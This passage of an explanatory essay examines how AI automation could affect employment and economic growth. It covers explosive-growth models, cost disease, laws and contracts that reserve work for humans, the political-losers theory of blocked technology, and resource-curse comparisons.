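Employers automate more work if AI improves steadily and they adopt it quickly than if there is an intelligence explosion and they adopt AI slowly, so Smith is right that AI could transform employment without an explosion. He is less convincing when he suggests that it may not matter much whether an explosion happens, because an explosion more than triples the work employers automate in the first five years, whether they adopt AI quickly or slowly.

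The table also applies only if an explosion would improve AI in every occupation. If Hanson is right that an explosion would improve AI at little besides mathematics and programming, most workers would notice hardly any difference between an explosion and steady progress.

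## Whether full automation would make the economy itself grow explosively

Economic growth is the rise in the value of everything an economy produces in a year, which economists usually measure as gross domestic product (GDP). AI capability can rise much faster than this output. If an AI solved every open problem in mathematics tomorrow, the economy would produce hardly any more houses, meals or electricity this year. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

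Full automation might end that stability. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if world output in one year is more than 30% higher than in any earlier year. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Explosive growth in this sense needn't accelerate, since output could grow by the same percentage every year.

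### When machines can build more machines

A haulage company can spend its profits on more lorries, but once it has more lorries than drivers, the extra ones stand idle. Similarly, the whole economy can turn its output into more machines but not into more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before.

Aghion and colleagues describe a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which human labor limits growth, so automating more tasks makes the economy grow faster. In the long run, output per person grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If technology improves by 1.3% a year, output per person grows by about 2% a year when people do two-thirds of the tasks, 4% when they do a third and 13% when they do a tenth. But growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century even though machines took over many tasks,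 so the model leaves out something important.

If machines do everything, including building more machines, labour no longer limits output at all. In the simplest case, output is proportional to capital, the stock of machines, buildings and equipment:

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy needs three units of capital for each unit of yearly output, so 300 units of capital produce 100 units of output. If it invests 30% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it adds 30 units of capital and loses 15, ending the year with 315 and growing by 5%. If it needed only one unit of capital for each unit of output, 100 units would produce 100, and it would add 30 and lose 5. The economy would then grow by 25% a year and double its output about every three years.

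The second economy grows faster because its machines are cheap relative to what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a machine able to replace an average US worker would have to cost no more than about $15,000 for the economy to grow 30% a year without any improvement in technology, if it invested 20% of its output. They think the computing would cost roughly that much, based on 2023 prices and a central estimate of how much computation a human brain does.

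This result depends heavily on its assumptions. With a high estimate of the brain's computation, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation also ignores depreciation and the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at about $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, the economy would have to invest about 83% of its output. Office work doesn't need robots, and both robots and computing would probably get cheaper. But growth of 30% without better technology would require cheap robots as well as cheap computing.

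### What would make growth accelerate

With technology fixed, a fully automated economy can grow fast, but its growth doesn't speed up. Growth accelerates only if technology also improves, so that each machine produces more. The table shows the yearly growth rate of the economy that starts with three units of capital per unit of output.

| Year | Technology stays fixed | Technology improves by 2% a year | Technology improves as output grows |
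|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 20 | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| 30 | 5% | 15% | infinite after 29 years |

Aghion and colleagues call the pattern in the third column a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any date. The last column shows a Type II explosion, or singular growth. It assumes that technology improves by 0.32% whenever output grows by 1%, because a richer economy can fund more automated research. That figure is the value of r that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the US economy. The column also assumes that research improves technology immediately, so a real economy would accelerate more slowly.

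With a fixed stock of chips, AI software would keep accelerating only if r were above 1. An r of 0.32 is enough here because the economy is also building more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth is that r + c is above 1, where c is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and technology stays the same. The table uses a c of 1, but with an r of 0.32, any c above 0.68 is enough.

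For example, if c is 0.8, doubling the number of machines and the amount of research eventually raises output about 2.2-fold, which is enough to more than double both again. The argument is strong if the estimate of r is right. But later work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found little evidence in the same data that research drives productivity, so the threshold of 0.68 is much less certain than it looks.

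Singular growth might not even require full automation. Aghion and colleagues show that machines could leave some tasks to people if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1. The condition is:

(effect of technology on output ÷ share of production tasks people do) × (share of research tasks machines do ÷ β) > 1

Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones model. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and β is 3.1, which corresponds to an r of 0.32. Output in the model then becomes infinite in finite time once machines do about 76% of the tasks in both production and research. Phil Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one.

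If the elasticity is below 1, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural assumption, 76% isn't enough, and machines would have to do every task.

Trammell and Anton Korinek have surveyed economic models of AI and growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the predictions of the models in the 2020 version range from a moderate acceleration in growth to infinite output in finite time. The mechanisms include machines replacing labour more easily, taking over more tasks and making research more productive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2025 version largely sets aside the difference between narrow and broad capabilities. This omission matters because an AI that could do all of AI research but couldn't build a house wouldn't meet the conditions for explosive economic growth.

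*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats an "industrial explosion" separately from progress in AI capabilities. In such an explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so physical production multiplies. This could happen with machines no more intelligent than ordinary workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 calculation.

Industrial growth could also help cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues add two economic loops to the software loop. In one, higher output pays for more training compute and data, and in the other, it pays for more research compute. AI progress becomes self-sustaining if the strengths of all three loops add up to more than 1. For example, strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would total 1.1, even though the software loop couldn't sustain the acceleration by itself. AI companies already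 spend their revenue on chips, but the loops are slower across a whole economy.

### How the hardest tasks hold growth back

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is an example. Aghion and colleagues use this "cost disease" to argue that the tasks hardest to improve would come to dominate spending and limit growth.

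Suppose a household spends £50 on manufactured goods and £50 on care, and always wants the two in equal amounts. If goods become 100 times cheaper, the household can buy almost twice as much of both, and 99% of its spending now goes on care. If goods become 100 times cheaper again, it can buy only 1% more.

The slow task could be one that machines do. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly because the laws of physics limit how much useful work a plant can get from heat. A superintelligent machine couldn't change those laws, though it might find other sources of energy. If an essential task can't improve much, full automation doesn't lead to singular growth.

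Almost complete automation can coexist with ordinary growth. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. They eventually do nearly every task, but growth settles at about 2% a year and workers still receive about two-thirds of income.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much such weak links matter. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth from then until 2023 wouldn't have happened. Machines improve much faster than people, so the main benefit of automating a task comes from the machine's later improvement. To make the estimate, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses automated each year, a method they themselves call "heroic".

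They then simulate the future with the model. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in that extreme case, the explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an earlier draft suggested output would be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. These figures are preliminary.

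Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is similarly cautious, based on Jones's arguments about weak links. Bayesian Investor writes in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that this view fits the historical scenario much better than the faster one, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then.

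Early growth can't easily settle this disagreement. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines take over tasks at a constant rate, growth is slow at first and becomes extremely fast near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. Decades of modest growth could therefore come before an explosion, or could mean that some bottlenecks will never disappear.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if some tasks always needed people. If machines could do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, output would rise 100-fold as people moved into the remaining tasks. Growth would be about 30% a year if that rise took 17 years, but only about 10% if it took 50. Growth would slow afterwards. The gain would be much smaller if chips and robots were scarce.

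Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease kept total growth low.

### Energy, materials and land

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If energy use grew in line with output at 30% a year, it would reach that limit in 26 years. But nobody could capture all that sunlight. Capturing 1% of it would supply only about ten times current use, and the economy would reach that limit in less than nine years. The energy supply therefore doesn't rule out a burst of explosive growth, but it could end one quickly unless machines became more efficient or people found other sources of energy.

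They also point out that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If built-up land expanded in proportion to output, output could grow more than sixtyfold before habitable land ran out. However, much of the remaining land is farmland and forest, so building on all of it would require another way to grow food.

Erdil and Besiroglu give no similar figure for materials such as copper, but their condition for acceleration suggests how much a scarce material would matter. If 1% more of everything except that material raised output by 0.9%, c would be 0.9, and growth could still accelerate with an r of 0.32. This assumes that other inputs can replace the material fairly easily. If they can't, the shortage limits output more as the economy grows, and c falls.

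Even if resources were plentiful, factories and power stations would take time to build. The fastest precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. They wouldn't find it very surprising if AI doubled that peak rate. But China could copy technology and industries that already existed elsewhere, while a fully automated economy would have to invent many of its own.

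### Regulation and the demand for human service

Governments could restrict the training of AI, ban it from certain work or require human supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would probably only delay explosive growth, because a country that dropped them would gain so much wealth and military power. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints.

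That is good evidence that countries find it hard to keep a valuable technology from their rivals, but weaker evidence that they would fail to restrict AI at home, since Britain was using the new machines itself. The rules also needn't mention AI, since planning law could delay robot-built power stations just as it delays new homes.

People may also want other people to do some work, such as teaching or therapy, even if machines could do it better. Erdil and Besiroglu think this applies to 5% to 10% of present tasks, which would leave room for output to grow more than a thousandfold. On the more pessimistic assumptions that 25% of tasks are reserved for people and the elasticity of substitution is one-third, output could still grow eightfold. That growth would be explosive if it happened within eight years, but would average only about 11% a year if it took twenty.

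These shares are all guesses, and demand for services performed by humans could grow as people got richer and machine-made goods became cheap. That demand would limit GDP rather than the number of robots, chips or weapons an automated economy could produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider each objection unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they don't dismiss the objections taken together. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI learns to do nearly all work. Tom Davidson's 2021 estimate was 30%. Both estimates are judgements about economies unlike any that exist, so neither deserves much confidence.

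### Which kind of automation leads to which kind of growth

| What machines do | What else happens | Likely growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually take over tasks, though some always need people | Human tasks remain hard to replace | Ordinary |
| Take over most tasks within a decade or two, but never all | Companies can build enough chips and robots | A burst, then a return to slower growth |
| Do all the work, including building more machines | Technology stays about the same | Steady, and fast if machines are cheap |
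| Do all the work | Technology improves at a steady rate | Accelerating, but never infinite |
| Do all the work, including research | Technology improves as output grows, and r + c is above 1 | Accelerating towards a singularity, until something runs out |

None of these cases requires an intelligence explosion, but one could make the last three more likely by producing better robots and automating the hardest tasks sooner. If it improved only software and mathematics, the economy would probably stay in the first row. The economy could also stay there even if machines replaced most office workers, as long as construction, care and other physical work still needed people.

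## How elites could decide which roles stay human

Even a machine that could do every job would do only the jobs people allowed it to do. Elites can keep work for people by requiring licences, passing laws that require a human to make certain decisions, leaving their own posts out of automation plans, making deals with unions, or paying extra for human service. Better technology may remove many practical obstacles to adoption, but it wouldn't remove legal or contractual ones.

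### Five ways to reserve work for people

A professional licence reserves work for people who have passed the profession's exams and can lose the right to practise. In August 2025, Illinois used licensing to restrict AI in therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but can't let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans that no professional reviews. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

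Other laws require a person at one step of a process. California's AB 1979 allows AI to advise hospitals and clinics, but PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that they can't let it replace a licensed professional's judgement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, it bars employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee based solely on an automated system's decision.

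SB 947 requires an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system to have a person corroborate the output, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The reviewer must use either the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact.

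Executives can protect their own posts without any new law, because they decide which posts to automate. A chief executive can ask consultants how many claims handlers AI could replace without asking whether it could replace chief executives. The managers Rost and Stephany surveyed expected AI to reduce hiring most at entry level, but they may be right about where AI works best, so their answers don't show that they were protecting themselves. Company law also helps those at the very top, since Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being.

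Governments have also modernised in ways that protected the people in charge. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) describe how Japan's leaders industrialised after 1868 while strengthening their own position. They stripped the great lords of their powers, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, and adopted a constitution that reserved the upper house largely for the ruling elite.

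Workers can win protection by bargaining if employers need them badly enough. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI can't count as a writer, and studios can't treat its output as source material. Treating it that way could have reduced a human writer's credit and pay. Studios can't force writers to use AI, and they have to tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

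Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which work without any human involvement. Ports can introduce semi-automated equipment if they agree on protections for workers.

Wealthy buyers can keep work human by paying people to do it. Quartz watches have been cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones since the 1970s, yet rich people still spend thousands of dollars on the mechanical kind. This demand keeps skilled watchmakers employed, but it didn't prevent the Swiss watch industry from losing more than half its jobs between 1970 and the mid-1980s.

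Rich buyers could keep certain roles human, but they couldn't employ most of the population unless they became much richer or wages fell a long way. As a rough calculation, suppose the richest 1% receive 20% of national income and spend a tenth of it, or 2% of national income, on human tutors, carers, cooks and musicians. If all pay together makes up 60% of national income, that money would employ one worker in thirty at average pay, or twice as many if average pay halved.

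### Why rulers block some technologies

People with the power to stop a new technology often allow it even when it costs them money. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) try to explain why. The usual theory is that technologies are blocked by "economic losers", such as a monopolist whose product is about to become obsolete. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that economic losers have rarely stopped a major change, and ask why a group powerful enough to block a technology wouldn't allow it and tax the profits.

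They answer that new technology can also take away the group's power. Once it loses power, it can't tax anyone, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate it later. The groups most likely to block a technology are therefore "political losers", which have power now and expect the technology to weaken it.

In their model, a ruler owns a business that a rival's better technology would destroy. The ruler compares the two options like this:

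gain from blocking = (q − s) × T + P − s × R

Here q is the ruler's chance of staying in power if he blocks the technology, and s is his chance if he allows it. T is what holding power is worth to him apart from the business, P is the profit from the old business, and R is what he could collect by taxing the new one. He blocks the technology if the gain from doing so is greater than the cost. In the table, q is 90%, P is 20, R is 30 and blocking costs 10.

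| Chance of staying in power if he allows it | Value of power | Gain from blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | −7 | Allows it |
| 50% | 100 | 45 | Blocks it |
| 50% | 10 | 9 | Allows it |

If the ruler stayed in power, he would earn more by taxing the new technology than by protecting his business. He blocks the technology only when it threatens his hold on power and that power is worth a lot to him.

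Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some European countries industrialised late. In 1850, Britain had 9,797 km of railway and Germany 5,856 km, but the Habsburg empire had 1,357 km and Russia only 501 km. Landowners controlled politics in all four places and had reason to expect industry to reduce their rents. British landowners didn't resist, because the House of Lords protected their position. German landowners were hostile at first, especially to factories in the east, but later allied with industrialists and won tariffs on imported food. The rulers of Russia and the Habsburg empire feared that railways and factories would bring revolution.

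The 2006 version of the theory adds that rulers allow new technology when they face strong competition for power, because voters or rivals would replace them if they held the country back. Rulers are most likely to block technology when they are fairly secure but could still lose power. A foreign threat makes blocking less likely. Russia began building railways on a large scale only after it lost the Crimean War, and Japan's leaders turned to industry after American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853.

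This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of the four countries speculative. Russia was also much poorer than Britain, so it would have had fewer railways anyway. Poverty is a less convincing explanation for the Habsburg empire, because Austria's income per person in 1820 was slightly higher than Germany's. However, that figure leaves out the empire's poorer regions.

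A more basic problem is that the theory can fit almost any outcome. If secure rulers allow technology, insecure ones block it and very insecure ones also allow it, we need to measure how secure rulers were before we know what they did. Tucker (2013) similarly complains in *Leave it to losers* that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once".

If the theory is right, governments will be quicker to restrict AI that helps their opponents organise, or that takes decisions away from officials, than AI that only replaces clerks. They would protect the clerks mainly if the clerks' anger threatened the people in power.

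### From the stocking frame to the Luddites

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in his 2019 book *The Technology Trap* that for centuries rulers and craft guilds held back machines that would replace workers, and that this is one reason the Industrial Revolution came so late. He says it could begin in Britain partly because the government started to side with the owners of machines.

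One of Frey's examples is William Lee, a clergyman from near Nottingham who invented a knitting machine called the stocking frame in 1589. Elizabeth I is supposed to have refused him a patent because the machine would turn her subjects who lived by knitting into beggars. Lee later took the machine to France.

The story fits the political-losers theory, since the queen had little to gain from cheaper stockings and something to fear from thousands of unemployed knitters. But it comes from a much later account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019), which also says Lee invented the machine because of a disappointed romance. Even if the queen said it, she may just have felt sorry for the knitters.

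Her refusal didn't keep machines out of knitting for long. The stocking frame spread in England after Lee's death, and by 1811 the people who worked the frames were fighting to protect their own livelihoods. Nottinghamshire's framework knitters were among the first Luddites, who broke machines in protest at low pay and cheap, badly made goods.

By the time of the Luddites, the government firmly opposed workers who attacked machines. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, describe earlier attacks, including one in 1768, when sawyers burned down a steam-powered sawmill in Limehouse, and riots in Lancashire in 1779. The government grew less tolerant of these protests because it considered machines essential to Britain's position in trade. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm points out that the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites greatly outnumbered the army Wellington took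 to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In 1812, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

Trade was one reason for the crackdown. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* also connects it with fear of sedition while Britain was at war with France. This complicates the political-losers theory, because fear of unrest may have led Elizabeth to reject a machine, but it led the government of 1812 to defend machines and punish the workers. The theory best explains the change if foreign competition had made giving up machines costly and the government expected its troops to win.

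The workers had good reasons to resist. Mechanisation eventually made almost everyone better off, but many of the people it displaced died before they could benefit. Frey and colleagues cite estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14%, even though people worked longer hours. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think prosperity probably spread more widely only after about 1850. They also describe how the economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery around 1820, after seeing what power looms did to the cotton weavers.

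Frey's history depends on distinguishing technology that replaces workers from technology that helps them. City Journal's review of the book objects that many inventions do both. Frey counts the plough as helping workers, for example, although it replaced human effort with animal power. Modern laws have the same difficulty. Software that writes up a therapist's notes helps the therapist, but it may replace the clerk who used to type them.

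### Which occupations win protection

The Luddites were skilled and numerous, but most of them couldn't vote, and their unions were illegal. Recent winners have had more power. Writers and dockworkers could stop work their employers couldn't easily do without. Therapists were already licensed and could argue that unqualified help was dangerous. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the state's new workplace laws.

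Most occupations lack these advantages. Only about a tenth of US workers belong to a union, and about a fifth hold an occupational licence. We can't tell from so few cases how much each advantage matters, especially since failed campaigns get less attention than successful ones.

Public sympathy doesn't seem to be enough to protect jobs from machines. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 58% of Americans wanted a limit on how many jobs companies could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper, but no such limit followed. They also found that between Mitt Romney's run in 2012 and Donald Trump's in 2016, the Republican share of the vote rose more in places where robot use had grown more. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won if robot use hadn't grown in the years just before the election, though this is a rough estimate. Voters who had lost out to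 robots may have helped elect Trump, but he had barely mentioned technology in his campaign.

Bargaining can also change what companies do with machines. The New Statesman reports research by Frey suggesting that robots tend to create jobs in Germany and remove them in the United States, and that strong unions may explain the difference. Germany also differs in other ways, such as its large export industries, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to unions.

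The changes to California's bill show which workers are easiest to leave out. In 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act that, according to National Law Review, would have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and dismissal, for both employees and independent contractors. In June, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed a version of the new bill that still covered "deactivation", which usually means cutting a driver or courier off from an app. The law that Newsom signed protects existing employees from automated discipline and dismissal.

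That leaves out the people AI may already be affecting most. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment weakened for young people in occupations exposed to AI because employers hired fewer of them. Employers can do that without dismissing anyone.

SB 947 also doesn't stop employers from eliminating jobs through automation. Another California law, SB 951, won't prevent those losses either, but it requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff. From January 2027, they must report how many people are affected, which parts of their jobs are being automated and what type of technology is being used. The state will publish summaries, which should give researchers much better data on displacement.

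### Protecting the public or protecting incumbents

The best case for requiring a person is that customers often can't judge the service. Someone in a mental health crisis may not recognise bad advice, and a chatbot can repeat the same mistake with a million users. A therapist who harms a client can lose her licence. On the use of automated systems to dismiss workers, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026) cites major concerns about fairness and transparency.

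The case against reserving roles for humans is that incumbents have always said they were protecting the public. The Inquisitive Biologist's *Book review* summarises the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie's argument that medieval guilds served their own members at the expense of everyone else. In 2015, a White House report on occupational licensing found that stricter rules usually raised prices, while most studies found no improvement in quality. However, those studies compared human workers with each other, so they offer little evidence on whether a therapist is safer than a chatbot.

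People can defend their work out of both concern for quality and self-interest. Before they turned to violence, textile workers petitioned Parliament on the grounds that badly made goods were ruining their craft's reputation, according to a Luddite scholar quoted in Korn Ferry's *The Original Luddites*. The goods may well have been worse, but the workers would also have gained from a ban.

A law that set a maximum rate of harmful errors would protect patients from bad therapists and bad machines alike. Illinois's law has no test that an AI could pass, so it will protect therapists from competition even if AI becomes safer than they are. It may also leave people who can't afford a therapist without help. In 2025, Utah instead allowed mental health chatbots but required companies to tell users they were talking to AI and to protect their data. If Utah's users come to no more harm than people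 in Illinois, the argument for a ban will be much weaker.

SB 947 mainly benefits employees whom an automated system might wrongly dismiss, while the managers who review the decisions mostly get extra work. This makes the law harder to explain as incumbents protecting their own jobs, although unions gain from rules that make dismissal more difficult.

### Whether the rules survive competition

A rule is easier to keep if the work has to happen where the rule applies. A ship carrying goods to New York can't unload at a cheaper port in Asia. Suppose an automated port in another country could save shipping companies $50 a container, but moving the container on to New York by land would cost an extra $300. That port wouldn't threaten the dockworkers' contract. If automation saved $400, shipping companies would start switching to the other port.

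Writers are more exposed, because a streaming service can buy a series from a foreign company that never signed the Hollywood agreement. Illinois can fine a company that offers AI therapy to state residents, but it will struggle to stop residents from asking a general-purpose chatbot for advice. In California, a new company can avoid many of the employment rules by using AI from the start and hiring almost no one.

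Countries also compete with each other. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that rulers will drop restrictions if falling behind leaves their country open to attack, as Russia's rulers did after the Crimean War. *Book review*, a response to Frey's book, argues against his fear that workers will again hold back technology. It argues that guilds and unions are much weaker than they used to be, and that governments now make international competitiveness a top priority.

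Competition between countries threatens some rules that reserve work for humans more than others. A country could let AI run its factories and weapons research while still requiring human therapists, since therapy has little effect on its military strength. If the restricted work is a small share of the economy, the country can bear the lost output for a long time.

Elites' own roles may be the safest. Judges, legislators and ministers face little direct competition, because a citizen can't take a criminal case to a cheaper foreign court or ask another country's parliament to pass a law. They also write or interpret the rules on whether a machine could replace them. Chief executives are less secure, because customers can move to a rival that AI runs better.

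### Keeping the title without the control

A person can keep a role after losing most of its power. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the emperor restored in Japan in 1868 was purely symbolic, while others ran the government. A manager who signs whatever an AI system recommends would be in a similar position.

SB 947 tries to prevent this. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that a manager can't merely approve the system's decision and must provide her own evidence. National Law Review describes a less strict rule, under which she can corroborate the decision with the same information the system used. If that information is wrong or incomplete, she may confirm the system's mistake.

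She also needs enough time. If she has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to look up a sales figure but not to interview a witness. Her employer might object if she kept disagreeing with a system it had paid for.

The other protections have similar weaknesses:

| Role | What the person keeps | How the role could still shrink |
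|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writer | Credit, pay and the right to refuse to use AI | Studios hire writers mainly to revise AI drafts |
| Dockworker | A part in operating the equipment | One person supervises several machines |
| Therapist in Illinois | Therapeutic decisions and conversations | One therapist approves a large number of AI-written treatment plans |
| Manager in California | The final check before a dismissal | The manager approves a long list of recommendations |

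Rules about staffing can protect jobs better than rules about AI. The 2023 writers' agreement also sets a minimum number of writers for many television series, so a studio can't replace most of the writers with AI and keep one person to sign the scripts. A law could protect therapists' jobs in a similar way by limiting how many clients each one may have.

We could test whether someone still has control by looking at how often she overrules the AI system and what happens when she does. If a manager rejects 10% of the system's recommendations and her employer accepts every rejection, her judgement clearly matters. If she never rejects any, the system may be excellent or she may have stopped checking. Her employer could find out which by secretly adding recommendations it knows are wrong.

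The same test would apply to elites. A minister who can't follow the analysis behind her policies, or a chief executive who approves strategies that only an AI understands, could keep their office, salary and legal authority while the AI makes the decisions.

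## What power people keep when their labour is no longer needed

Elites have good reasons to share income and power with people whose labour they need. Workers can strike, taxpayers can evade taxes, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did all this work, people would lose these ways to pressure employers and governments.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can help the powerful keep their positions or force them out. AI that replaced labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

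Suppose a government spends $10,000 on training a worker, her pay rises by $3,000 a year, and she pays 30% of the increase in tax. The government gets its money back in about eleven years. But if a machine does her job for less than she could live on, training her brings in no extra tax. Drago and Laine accept that parents might still want human teachers, but they think governments would have no incentive to fund the schools.

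Governments already spend a great deal on people whose labour they don't need. Pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich countries, though few pensioners will work again. Pensioners can vote, and most workers have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves. A group can therefore keep an income without working, at least while it has votes and allies who work.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

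Drago and Laine compare future AI economies with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a natural resource rather than their citizens' work. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. This is a poor example because untapped minerals bring in no revenue and the country has been through long wars.

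The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource revenues of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since then. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

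Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers usually keep the money for a small circle unless they fear a revolt. When Oman's sultan took power in 1970, he faced a rebellion in the south, so he had a reason to win support with public services. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would make revolts less frightening.

Some writers exaggerate the resource curse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's low rate of child deaths.

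Research covering many countries gives mixed results. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the evidence and concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. It also links oil to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

Other researchers doubt that resources prevent democracy. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who found that even dependence on natural resources doesn't undermine democratisation. It also describes Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte's argument that conflict and bad institutions cause this dependence. Suppose a country earns $10 billion from oil and $90 billion from everything else. If a civil war cuts the rest to $10 billion, oil rises from 10% of the economy to 50%, even if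 oil had nothing to do with the war.

Oil may have helped democracy in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than the region's other countries, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has put much of the money into a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per person. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. This fits a finding by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

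The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is much better than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. That is encouraging for countries that are democratic when AI arrives. But Norwegians still work, pay income tax and serve in the army, so even Norway can't show what happens to a democracy that no longer needs its people for any of these things.

### Why elites extended the vote

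In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to poorer men, who could use it to tax the rich. The elites could have tried to calm the poor with money instead. But the poor could threaten a revolution only occasionally, for instance during an economic crisis, and the elites could stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it gave the poor a lasting influence over taxes and spending.

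As a simplified example, suppose elites can afford to pay each worker up to £10 a year but will pay only in years when workers could revolt. A revolution would be worth a net £4 a year to each worker.

| Years in which workers could revolt | Average yearly value of the payments | What elites do |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Share neither money nor power |
| One in ten | £1 | Extend the vote |
| Eight in ten | £8 | Pay workers but keep power |

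Acemoglu and Robinson think Germany fits the last row of the table. Its socialist movement was a constant threat, and it developed a welfare state before its elected parliament had much power.

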